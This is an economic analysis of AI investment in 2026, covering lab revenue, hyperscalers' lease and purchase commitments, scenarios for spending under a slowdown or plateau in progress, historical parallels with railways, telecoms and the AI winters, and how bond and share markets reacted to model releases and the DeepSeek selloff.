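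Anthropic's annualized revenue is now fairly close to $100 billion, and OpenAI's is about halfway there. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). By the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), and its yearly rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. These yearly rates extend a short recent period to twelve months, so they are less reliable than the quarterly figures.

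The growth doesn't show how much adoption alone can raise revenue, because both labs released much better models while their revenue was rising. OpenAI's last two months are a little more informative. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company's annualized revenue stayed roughly flat through October and November and ended about 20% below its internal expectations. GPT-6.2's poor reception was partly to blame, but it can't explain the whole period because OpenAI released the model only in mid-November. Although revenue stopped growing without falling, OpenAI was losing ground to rivals whose models were improving, which wouldn't happen in a general plateau.

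Anthropic's revenue roughly covers its existing business, including research, but wouldn't cover the computing it has agreed to buy and lease if growth stopped. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of only $567 million, after $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. But it has made $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, it would take in about $340 billion by then. Even $100 billion a year wouldn't be enough. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could cover the difference for a while, but its commitments are for a much larger business than it has now. Anthropic itself warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply,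 according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

OpenAI has less financial room. Forlini reports that it expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last just under three years at that rate. If progress stalled, a lab could save money by cutting research, since larger training runs would no longer bring much improvement. That would help the lab survive, but it would also rent less of the computing capacity that the hyperscalers are building.

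Nesov's estimate is therefore better evidence that the labs would survive a plateau than that data-centre spending would hold up. At his prices, building 5 gigawatts each for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would cost $800 billion to $1 trillion. Replacing that equipment as it depreciates, at 25% a year, would cost $200–250 billion annually, between a quarter and a third of what the hyperscalers are spending in 2026. The hyperscalers also have other customers. In Wachter and Wachter's no-breakthrough case, they would keep $1,763 billion of equipment, which equals about 39 gigawatts at Nesov's prices, roughly twice his total for the four companies.

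Adoption would also have to grow quickly, because compute keeps getting cheaper. At the long-run rate of improvement, equipment of the same dollar value can handle about 40% more use each year. Keeping capital spending at its 2026 level through 2027 would increase the total value of equipment by 28%, so use would have to grow by about 80% to match the added capacity. AI use has recently grown faster than that, but models were improving at the same time.

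Even if use kept growing, the labs might have to charge less for it if cheaper models caught up with theirs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays constant, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The performance gap between them eventually closes if the measure of performance has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

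They illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so eventually a cheap model is practically as good for this engineer as the frontier model. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible tasks. There is no maximum length, so this engineer always gains something from the frontier model.

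If progress stalled, the second engineer would also reach a limit. If more compute no longer let frontier models do longer tasks, cheaper models could catch up on task length too, unless they stalled earlier. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year. A frontier lab that could no longer stay ahead would probably have to cut its prices. So far, price cuts have been small compared with revenue growth. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, while its total revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

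Price cuts would hurt labs more than data centre owners, who can rent chips to whichever developer has the customers. But if the cheaper models also needed less compute for each task, owners could fill their data centres only if lower prices attracted enough new use.

Wachter and Wachter point to American railways as a case where building continued long after the first boom. The network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890, and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. Companies added an average of about 3,900 miles a year up to 1890 and 3,500 a year from then until the peak. There were severe busts along the way, including one after the financial panic of 1873. Track lasts for decades, so a railway that built too early could wait for traffic to arrive. If an AI company waited four years for customers, its chips would have lost most of their value.

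### Slowdown, plateau or full stop

In a slowdown, companies still want more equipment, but less than they had planned. In a plateau at a commercially useful level, existing models are good enough to justify the equipment in place and perhaps some more. In a full stop, companies want no more equipment and may already have too much.

The next table applies the accelerator formula to each case, assuming companies recognise at the start of 2027 which case they are in. It uses Wachter and Wachter's result that the amount of equipment companies want is proportional to its productivity, and starts from $620 billion in 2022. It ignores contracts and construction already under way, which would delay any fall in spending.

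| Case | Change in the stock companies want | Capex in 2027 ($ billion) | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and spending as planned | +51% | 1,090 | +44% |
| Slowdown, with the stock growing half as fast | +25% | 715 | −5% |
| Useful plateau, AI capital 2.7 times as productive as in 2022 | +17% | 600 | −21% |
| Full stop, 2.3 times as productive | 0% | 360 | −53% |
| Full stop, 2 times as productive | −13% | 170 | −78% |
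| Full stop, 1.5 times as productive | −35% | 0 | −100% |

Even a marked slowdown would leave spending almost level, though that would shock chipmakers and builders who had prepared for 44% growth. In the useful plateau scenario, spending would fall moderately at first, then settle at a little over $400 billion a year once companies had the equipment they wanted.

The outcome depends most on how productive AI capital already is. If it is 2.7 times as productive as in 2022, spending falls by a fifth when progress stops. If it is only twice as productive, which would be a remarkable success for any technology, spending falls by almost four-fifths. Wachter and Wachter's figure of 2.7 is only what managers appear to believe, so we can't use the spending figures to determine which fall to expect. The labs' revenue is better evidence, and it currently suggests that existing models are worth a lot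 to customers but not yet enough to pay for everything the labs have ordered.

A later stall would probably do more damage. If the hyperscalers spend as forecast in 2027 and then want no further growth, their spending would fall by about $550 billion, compared with about $400 billion if they stopped a year earlier. Nesov expects debt to widen the difference. The labs could each pay for a few gigawatts out of revenue. But to keep increasing training compute at the past rate, they would have to borrow much of the money, and they would need much better models to attract it. If progress then stopped, they would still owe the debt.

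## How fast could spending fall?

If AI companies decided to cut back, they could stop ordering many of their chips within months, but they would keep paying for leases and power contracts for years. The contracts they signed in 2026 make a collapse in spending within a year less likely than it was in 2025. In two earlier investment booms, British railways and American telecommunications, spending halved over two to three years, although both technologies were still improving.

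### What companies can cancel

At the end of October 2026, the five hyperscalers had committed to about $3.2 trillion in future payments, according to a Bloomberg count reported in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion was for leases that had not begun and $1.9 trillion was for other purchases. The total is four times what the companies will spend on capex this year, but some of the contracts run for decades and some have little to do with data centres.

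Chip orders have traditionally been the easiest to cancel. Nvidia has warned in annual reports that most customers buy through purchase orders, which they can cancel or delay with little notice and no penalty. Amazon leaves ordinary open orders out of its disclosed commitments because it can generally cancel them, according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), the investment site Second Order's guide to the September filings.

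Because of shortages, some buyers have signed firmer contracts. Alphabet has reserved suppliers' production capacity until 2032 and expects to make most of the payments by the end of 2031. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley analysis that put Alphabet's purchase commitments at $72.5 billion for 2025 and $707 billion by mid-2026, so Alphabet could have cut its orders much more freely a year ago. But its disclosed total probably overstates what it has to pay, because it counts the contractual maximum wherever price or volume can vary, while Amazon and Meta count only the minimum.

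A company can usually stop constructing a building partway through if it pays for the work already done and the contractor's costs of stopping. But a half-finished data centre earns nothing, so it often makes sense to finish the building and put off buying the chips. Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets being built or assembled at the end of September, more than the $132 billion it had spent on capex in the previous nine months.

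Signed leases are harder to cancel. An Alphabet filing quoted by Fortune (2026) describes lease terms of one to 25 years as noncancelable. Meta's new leases run for up to 30 years. The tenant pays nothing until the landlord hands over a usable building, so payments on a lease signed in 2026 may not start until 2029. According to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), Microsoft expects its signed leases to begin between its 2027 and 2034 financial years, and Meta expects its own to begin between late 2026 and 2036.

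These leases have grown very quickly. Microsoft (2025) reported a total of $92.7 billion in June 2025, with terms of up to 20 years. The total reached $196.6 billion in March 2026 and $329.1 billion in June 2026. The next table gives the figures for all five companies in billions of dollars. The middle column comes from Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). In the last column, the combined figure for Microsoft and Oracle is Sean's total minus the other three companies' figures.

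| Leases signed but not begun | Mid-2026 | Latest filings in November |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Oracle | 589 | 653 |
| Meta | 279 | 356 |
| Amazon | 137 | 165 |
| Alphabet | 85 | 131 |
| Total | 1,091 | 1,304 |

In February the rating agency Moody's had counted $662 billion, so the total roughly doubled in nine months. These totals add up payments over many years without discounting them, so they aren't comparable with debt. According to BTW Media, some of Microsoft's $329.1 billion also depends on conditions, and the company doesn't disclose how much.

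A tenant can walk away from a lease before signing it. In early 2025 the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some leases and stopped turning preliminary agreements into formal ones, a tactic Meta had used when it cut its capital spending (Fortune (2025)). Many observers wondered whether Microsoft had come to doubt demand for AI. But by June 2026 Microsoft's pipeline of signed leases was three and a half times as large as a year earlier, so the cancellations were not the start of a general retreat.

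Power contracts last longer than most leases. Alphabet's energy agreements run for three to 26 years, with obligations until 2054. They generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it uses less, and they carry substantial termination fees. A company with too much power may be able to resell it and lose only the difference between the contract price and the market price. Meta has also signed clean-energy contracts of nine to 25 years that set no fixed volume, and it doesn't include them in its total.

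Some AI labs' contracts for computing power, such as Anthropic's with Microsoft, are just as strict. Other deals are more flexible. Meta may owe a cloud provider up to $14.7 billion over five years, but it would owe less if the provider sold the capacity to someone else. That clause would help Meta if it alone had ordered too much, but not if every company wanted to cut back at once.

### How much of next year's spending is fixed?

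The filings give some idea of how much the companies would have to spend even if they ordered nothing more. The next table compares payments due over roughly the next year with the midpoint of each company's 2026 capex guidance, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Payments already promised | Period | Capex guidance for 2026 | Promised payments as a share of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63.9 | 2027 | 220 | 29% |
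| Meta | 121.4 | 2027 | 140 | 87% |
| Alphabet | 213.4 | October 2026 to September 2027 | 200 | 107% |

The shares differ partly because the companies count different things. Amazon's figure covers only agreements to buy property and equipment. Meta's includes rented cloud capacity, which is an operating expense, and hardware for its virtual-reality products. Alphabet's includes energy, content licences and ordinary purchase orders, some of which it could perhaps cancel.

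The three companies have promised to pay about $399 billion, compared with their 2026 capex guidance of $560 billion. If they bought only what they had already promised to buy, their capex would fall by 29% or more, since part of the $399 billion isn't capex. The accelerator effect implies a much larger fall, of 53%, if the hyperscalers want no more growth in their equipment.

Contracts commit companies to much less spending in 2028. Amazon's promised purchases of property and equipment fall from $63.9 billion in 2027 to $25.2 billion in 2028, which is 11% of what it plans to spend this year. Meta has another $287 billion due after 2027, but spread over many years. A company that decided in early 2027 to stop investing could therefore cut spending much more in 2028 than in 2027, though it would still owe rent on buildings it had leased.

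Reported capex can also fall when companies haven't cut anything. Under US accounting rules, one test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's useful life. Microsoft recently raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole life and now covers only 60% of it, so more of Microsoft's leases count as operating leases, which are not part of its capex. BTW Media reports that this change lowered Microsoft's expected capex for 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing its investment plans. The October cut to $170 billion came from late deliveries, so the forecast fell by $20 billion in a few months without any decision to build less.

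### Who takes the loss?

A long contract may keep a company paying, but it can also move the loss to someone else. According to the Morgan Stanley analysis that Axios describes, developers and suppliers borrow against the hyperscalers' promises and build before the hyperscalers have paid anything. A hyperscaler that no longer needs a building can keep paying for it or renegotiate. If it renegotiates, the developer still has to repay its lenders.

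Oracle could still owe rent on data centres after its customers leave. It had signed $260 billion of leases by the end of May, nearly all for data centres, with most terms running 15 to 19 years. Oracle has warned that these leases may not match its customers' contracts, Reuters reports. Suppose Oracle leases a data centre for 15 years at $1 billion a year and rents the computing power to an AI lab for five. After five years the lab could cut its spending without breaking any contract, and Oracle would have to find another customer or cover the remaining $10 billion itself.

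Even a short lease can leave the tenant with most of the risk. Hyperscalers have been choosing leases of about five years instead of the usual 10 to 15, and landlords ask for a residual value guarantee in return (GlobeSt (2026)). This is a promise to compensate the landlord if the tenant leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount. For example, a tenant might guarantee that a $1 billion data centre will be worth $700 million after five years. If demand for AI computing has collapsed and the building is worth $400 million, the tenant can leave but has to pay the landlord the $300 million difference.

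Alphabet has also taken on risk from other companies' leases. At the end of September it was guaranteeing $48 billion of their data-centre rent, up from $16.9 billion in December, and it has promised another $27.7 billion of guarantees (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). Lenders have financed these projects because they trust Alphabet. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the building, so a neocloud's failure could leave Alphabet with extra capacity just when it wanted less.

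Losses can also pass the other way, from a large company to its smaller suppliers. In November, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing which neoclouds to keep using and had not yet decided (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026)). Microsoft has also reportedly let a deal for Oracle's AI computing lapse. When Microsoft stops renting capacity, its capex doesn't change, because it recorded the rent as an operating expense. But the supplier loses revenue it needs to repay its debts and will probably build less. Most published spending totals leave out the neoclouds, so the first cuts might not appear in those totals.

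### Lead times and stopping points

The larger a project is, the longer a company has to wait to find out whether it was worth building. Epoch AI estimated how this waiting time grows with the amount that a single AI lab invests in compute:

| Investment by one lab | What takes the time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
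| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Between the first row and the last, investment rises about ten-thousandfold and the lead time rises by four or five years, or about one year for each tenfold rise in compute. These estimates are rough. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI thinks the true effect could be half as large.

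Epoch AI argues that long lead times and uncertain returns will lead investors to build in stages. Suppose a lab could eventually use $1 trillion of compute but doesn't know whether customers will pay for the results. It could build $10 billion first, then $100 billion, then the full trillion. If the $100 billion stage disappointed, the lab could stop after spending $110 billion. A lab that had ordered everything at the start would have lost far more. But each stage takes longer than the last, so a lab that waits for results before ordering the next stage grows more and more slowly.

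Companies can also stop partway through a stage. Developers put up large sites one building at a time, so a company can cancel the later buildings. It can also leave part of a finished building empty or choose not to renew a cloud contract. Leaving a finished building without chips still saves most of the money, because the chips cost much more than the building.

Companies lose some of these chances to stop when they order the next stage before seeing results from the last. For example, a company whose data centres take three years to complete might order 100 in 2024, 150 in 2025 and 225 in 2026, measured by cost. If it stops ordering at the start of 2027 but completes its existing orders, it receives 100 that year, 150 in 2028 and 225 in 2029, then nothing in 2030. Deliveries more than double after the company has decided to stop, and outsiders who track only completed data centres would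 learn about the decision three years late.

Using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI forecast that growth in compute would soon slow. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and this amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

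Spending in 2026 has not slowed in this way. Fitzgerald found that four hyperscalers spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. But Epoch AI was forecasting one lab's stock of compute, whereas capex is the whole industry's yearly spending, so it is fairer to compare growth in the equipment in service. If equipment lasts two years, the five hyperscalers' stock grows about 1.9-fold in 2026 and would grow about 1.6-fold in 2027, on Wachter and Wachter's estimates. The 2027 rate would be slightly above Epoch AI's slower path.

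Epoch AI may have been wrong to assume that investors need to see a finished project's returns before paying for a much larger one. It acknowledged that better early measures of economic value would weaken its argument, and revenue is now one such measure. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which gave its backers a reason to order more before the data centres under construction had opened. If revenue levelled off, investors could also stop sooner.

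### Railways, telecoms and the AI winters

Past technology booms show how quickly investment has fallen and whether a technical plateau caused the fall. The railway figures in the next table are rounded from estimates by the economic historian B. R. Mitchell, and the telecoms figures from a series kept by the industry association USTelecom.

| Case | Yearly spending at the peak | Yearly spending afterwards | Had the technology stopped improving? |
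|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | About £44 million in 1847 | About £10 million in the early 1850s | No |
| American telecoms | About $118 billion in 2000 | About $57 billion in 2003 | No |
| AI research, 1974–80 | No reliable yearly series | Deep cuts in Britain, smaller ones in the US | Funders thought the main methods had failed |
| AI research, 1987–93 | No reliable yearly series | Cuts in US military funding and a collapse in sales of specialised computers | Expert systems had disappointed, but other methods were improving |

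In the 1840s, British investors could buy a railway share with a small deposit. The company then called for the rest of the money in instalments as it built the line. Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and fell by about two-thirds over the next five years. But shareholders still owed the instalments, and companies had permission from Parliament to build thousands of miles of track. Railway spending kept rising for two years after share prices peaked, reaching nearly 7% of national income in 1847.

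A poor harvest then forced Britain to pay for large grain imports, credit tightened, and in October 1847 a financial panic pushed the Bank of England's interest rate to 8%. Many shareholders could not pay the further instalments due on their shares. Companies delayed or gave up projects, and never built about a third of the mileage that Parliament had authorised. Meanwhile, locomotives were still getting faster, and between 1845 and 1850 the length of line in use more than doubled and passenger numbers roughly doubled. But profits disappointed because companies had built too many competing lines at too high a cost.

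The instalments resemble today's signed leases, since both commit people to pay for projects that don't yet exist. In the 1840s those promises delayed the fall in spending but did not prevent it. The comparison is imperfect because hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, while many railway shareholders had few other resources.

American telecoms companies also borrowed heavily to build ahead of demand. After a 1996 law opened the industry to more competition, new companies laid long-distance fibre networks alongside those of the established carriers. Some relied on the widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. A company that used the first figure to plan two years ahead would have prepared for about 160 times as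 much traffic, instead of four times as much.

Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and investors soon became unwilling to fund unprofitable carriers. Carriers' capital spending fell a little in 2001 and most steeply in 2002, when the network operators Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt. In 2022, capital spending was still about $102 billion, less than in 2000 even without adjusting for inflation. Suppliers fared worse than carriers. The revenue of Nortel, a leading maker of optical equipment, fell by more than 60% between 2000 and 2002. Nortel and its rival Lucent had also lent customers money to buy their equipment, so they lost both sales and loans.

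Optical transmission kept improving throughout the crash. In March 2001, a year after the share-price peak, teams at NEC and Alcatel each reported sending more than 10 terabits a second through a single fibre. By 2007 the laboratory record was about 25 terabits. Commercial systems carried 10 gigabits a second on each wavelength of light around 2000, 40 gigabits later in the decade and 100 gigabits by 2010.

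Progress did slow, however, with the laboratory record growing by roughly 15% a year between 2001 and 2007, far less than in the 1990s. This slowdown came after investment fell, so it can't have caused the fall. The fall may have caused the slowdown, because companies like Lucent and Nortel cut research when their revenue collapsed, although engineers were also running out of easy improvements. Better transmission had even made the glut worse, because each improvement let carriers send more data through fibre they had already laid, which reduced their need for new fibre.

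The AI winters, periods when funding and interest in AI fell sharply, are a better precedent for a plateau in progress. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and argued that its methods worked on toy problems but failed on realistic ones, where the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. British funders then withdrew support from most AI research, and large-scale funding returned only in 1983, with the government's Alvey programme.

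The American cuts had more mixed causes. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose, which made general AI research harder to justify whatever its results. DARPA, the department's research agency, also let its speech-recognition programme end in 1976, after five years at about $3 million a year. The programme had made real progress, but the results weren't useful enough for DARPA to keep funding it. One of its systems, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, met most of the original targets and could recognise about 1,000 words, but it needed a very restricted grammar and ran too slowly for practical use.

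The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write down after interviewing specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain and often failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Many ran on specialised computers called Lisp machines, a business worth roughly half a billion dollars a year. That market collapsed from 1987, largely because cheaper general-purpose workstations had become good enough to replace the machines. Around the same time, new leaders at DARPA decided that expert systems were not a promising route to general AI and cut funding for them.

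AI research as a whole was still improving. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training neural networks that is still in use. By the end of the decade a network at Bell Labs could read handwritten postcodes. Funders were right that expert systems had reached their limits, but many also lost interest in the methods that later succeeded.

These cases support only part of the plateau argument. The AI winters show that funders may cut spending when they judge that a technology has stalled, even if they are only partly right. But most of the money then came from government research budgets, which officials could cut without leaving expensive equipment idle, and the technology had few paying customers. Today's AI companies would lose far more revenue by stopping, and they have far larger contracts to honour.

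Railways and telecoms are closer to today's data centres in scale and in how companies paid for them. In both, spending collapsed because companies had built too much and could no longer raise money. The technology kept improving and its use kept growing, so it would have been wrong to infer a technical plateau from either collapse. Since neither technology plateaued, we can't use these cases to learn how companies would have reacted if one had.

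AI spending could fall faster than investment in railways or telecoms did. Much of the money in those booms went into track, tunnels and cables, which took years to build. At Microsoft, about three-quarters of capital spending now goes on processors and other short-lived equipment. A company that hasn't reserved its supply can stop buying chips in about six months. Alphabet's supply agreements would slow its cuts, but a company with Amazon's mix of contracts could halve its spending in little more than a year.

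## How quickly do investors and companies react to news about AI progress?

News of a plateau could reduce spending within a year, either because companies cut their own plans or because investors stop providing the money. Share prices have moved sharply within days of AI news, although in the most famous case investors took a week to notice it. Companies' spending has been far steadier. When news reports in November 2024 suggested that the main way of improving models was failing, companies changed how they used their computing power and kept buying more of it.

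### Bond yields around model releases

Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies, which compare how a price moved in a short window around some news with how it would probably have moved anyway. Suppose a chipmaker's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the whole market. If the market falls 2% on the day of an announcement, the shares would be expected to fall 3%. If they fall 5%, the extra 2% is the abnormal return. The total reaction is the sum of the abnormal returns over the window.

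A short window leaves less time for unrelated news to affect the price, but it misses any reaction that comes late, or early because of leaks. Prices respond only to surprises. If investors already expect a weak model, its release may not move the price.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) applied the method to US government bonds. Share prices depend on expected profits as well as interest rates, whereas the price of a safe bond depends mainly on how much investors value having money later rather than now. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, they have less reason to save, and interest rates should rise. Fear of human extinction should have the same effect, since savings would then be useless.

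The study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. To check whether the falls could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. They also sorted the releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved earlier or later. The next table shows how likely a result at least this extreme would be if releases had no effect, adjusted for the many kinds of bond they tested.

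| Releases | Number | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Forecast moved earlier | 17 | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Forecast moved later | 13 | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Yields fell when a release made forecasters expect general AI sooner, but didn't move significantly when a release made them expect it later. That looks like a reaction to the pace of progress, but its timing and direction are odd.

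Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders see models early, but METR, for example, got access to GPT-4.5 only seven days ahead, so leaks may not explain all of the early drop. In theory, faster progress should also raise yields, not lower them. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the drop would mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome (catastrophe or limitless abundance) about 0.1 percentage points less likely each year. It is hard to see why a better AI model would do either.

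Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author offer another explanation in thetwocents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They argue that faster growth would make government bonds safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy much more than public spending does. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in. By that estimate, the 9-basis-point fall they report for an earlier sample of 17 releases would need only about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth a year.

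The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around 24 closed releases but rose by about 10 around 23 open ones, so the overall effect was roughly zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. He also notes that the closed releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged about 4.25%. That would be a surprisingly large effect for AI news alone.

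Another problem is that the releases are close together, so one piece of other news can affect several windows. For example, the stock-market fall of 27 January 2025 came within the 30 trading days before five of the releases. When Andrews and Farboodi dropped up to three release dates at a time, yields still fell around the faster-progress releases, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

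The 13 releases that delayed the forecast matter most for the plateau argument, but they are weak examples of bad news. On average, even those releases slightly raised the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 on another Metaculus question. One hint that investors do react to disappointment is that the extra interest companies pay compared with the government rose significantly around the 13 releases. Lenders may have become more cautious, but Andrews and Farboodi checked many kinds of prices, and one or two would probably move by chance.

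### Share prices after ChatGPT and later releases

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around the same releases. Other researchers have found clearer patterns by comparing companies, since good news for one can be bad news for another.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, scored companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect, then calculated the return from buying shares in the most exposed companies and betting against the least exposed. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, this portfolio gained 0.44% a day, or roughly 4.5% in all. *AI and Finance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that the gap in returns between the two groups opened right after the release and widened when OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March.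 Some investors therefore reacted at once, but if all of them had understood the news immediately, most of the gain would have come in the first day or two.

The results for later releases are similarly mixed. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models, to measure how closely each company's shares moved with growth in AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. Around releases by frontier developers, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9% and only marginally statistically significant.

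Shares in the most exposed companies also outperformed by 0.34% a week when no frontier developer had released a model. Investors may have kept learning between releases, from customers' experience or companies' results. The gap may also be a higher return for holding riskier shares, in which case it has little to do with news.

A much smaller study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), followed 31 companies through several pieces of news about AI agents in early 2026. Around 24 February, share prices fell most at companies that maintain old computer systems, whose revenue would suffer most if AI made modernising those systems quick and cheap, and trading in their shares was about double its normal level. The study included only eight such companies, so this is suggestive at best, but it shows that news of better AI can lower share prices.

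### The DeepSeek crash

In January 2025 a Chinese AI company, DeepSeek, set off the largest one-day loss of value any company had ever suffered. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares share prices before and after. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, tracks public interest over the same days using web searches. Together with market reports, they give this sequence:

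| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes a paper on its V3 model and puts the cost of training at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments |
| Monday 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model built on V3, while US markets are closed |
| 21–24 January | US web searches for DeepSeek climb steadily, with no large market reaction |
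| Sunday 26 January | DeepSeek's app becomes the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store |
| Monday 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17%, wiping out about $590 billion |
| Tuesday 28 January | Nvidia's shares rise 8.9%, and searches peak |
| Wednesday 29 January | Microsoft and Meta defend their spending plans |

By one measure, investors reacted slowly to DeepSeek's R1 model. When the crash came, the cost figure that frightened them had been public for about a month, and R1 had been available for four full trading days. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), machine-learning specialists noticed R1 immediately, a week before public attention peaked. The biggest change over the weekend before the crash was in the number of people who had heard of DeepSeek.

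Part of the delay may have been reasonable caution, though. The V3 paper showed that DeepSeek could train a good model cheaply, but it was R1 that matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science problems, at about one twenty-seventh of the price of o1's preview version. Investors also had reason to wait for outsiders to try the model, because DeepSeek had reported its training costs itself. Taboga notes that share prices moved after the first adoption figures and independent analyses circulated.

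Once investors reacted, they did so very quickly. On 27 January, companies in chips, power and AI infrastructure lost more than $1 trillion in combined market value, according to Nukta's *US tech shares recover some losses from steep DeepSeek selloff* (2025). The next day Nvidia recovered over 40% of its loss but was still about 10% below its price before the weekend. Little new information had arrived overnight, so at least some of the fall was probably an overreaction.

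The rest of the fall is harder to judge. Investors mainly worried that companies would need far fewer chips if a leading model cost so little to train. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, which leaves little doubt that demand for chips grew. Weekly use on OpenRouter also rose, from about 0.5 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, so its growth may not be typical. If serving a request costs a twentieth as much and people make 40 times as many requests, total spending doubles. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

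Reinicke reported in *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* that Nvidia's shares had risen 58% between the selloff and January 2026. That would put them about 31% above their price before the selloff. But investors' fears may still have been sensible. A 17% fall is what you would expect if they had come to see a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth only half as much. The shares could have recovered even if investors were right about those odds.

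Investors were reacting to faster progress in algorithms, not to a plateau. DeepSeek had shown that a given amount of computing power could achieve more than people thought. Companies that mainly buy computing power had less to fear from this than companies that sell it, and Meta's shares rose 1.9% on the day of the crash. Zhao found the same split. From 21 to 28 January, American companies that had mentioned generative AI on their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls did about 1.2% better than those that hadn't, while AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an abnormal return of −4.6%.

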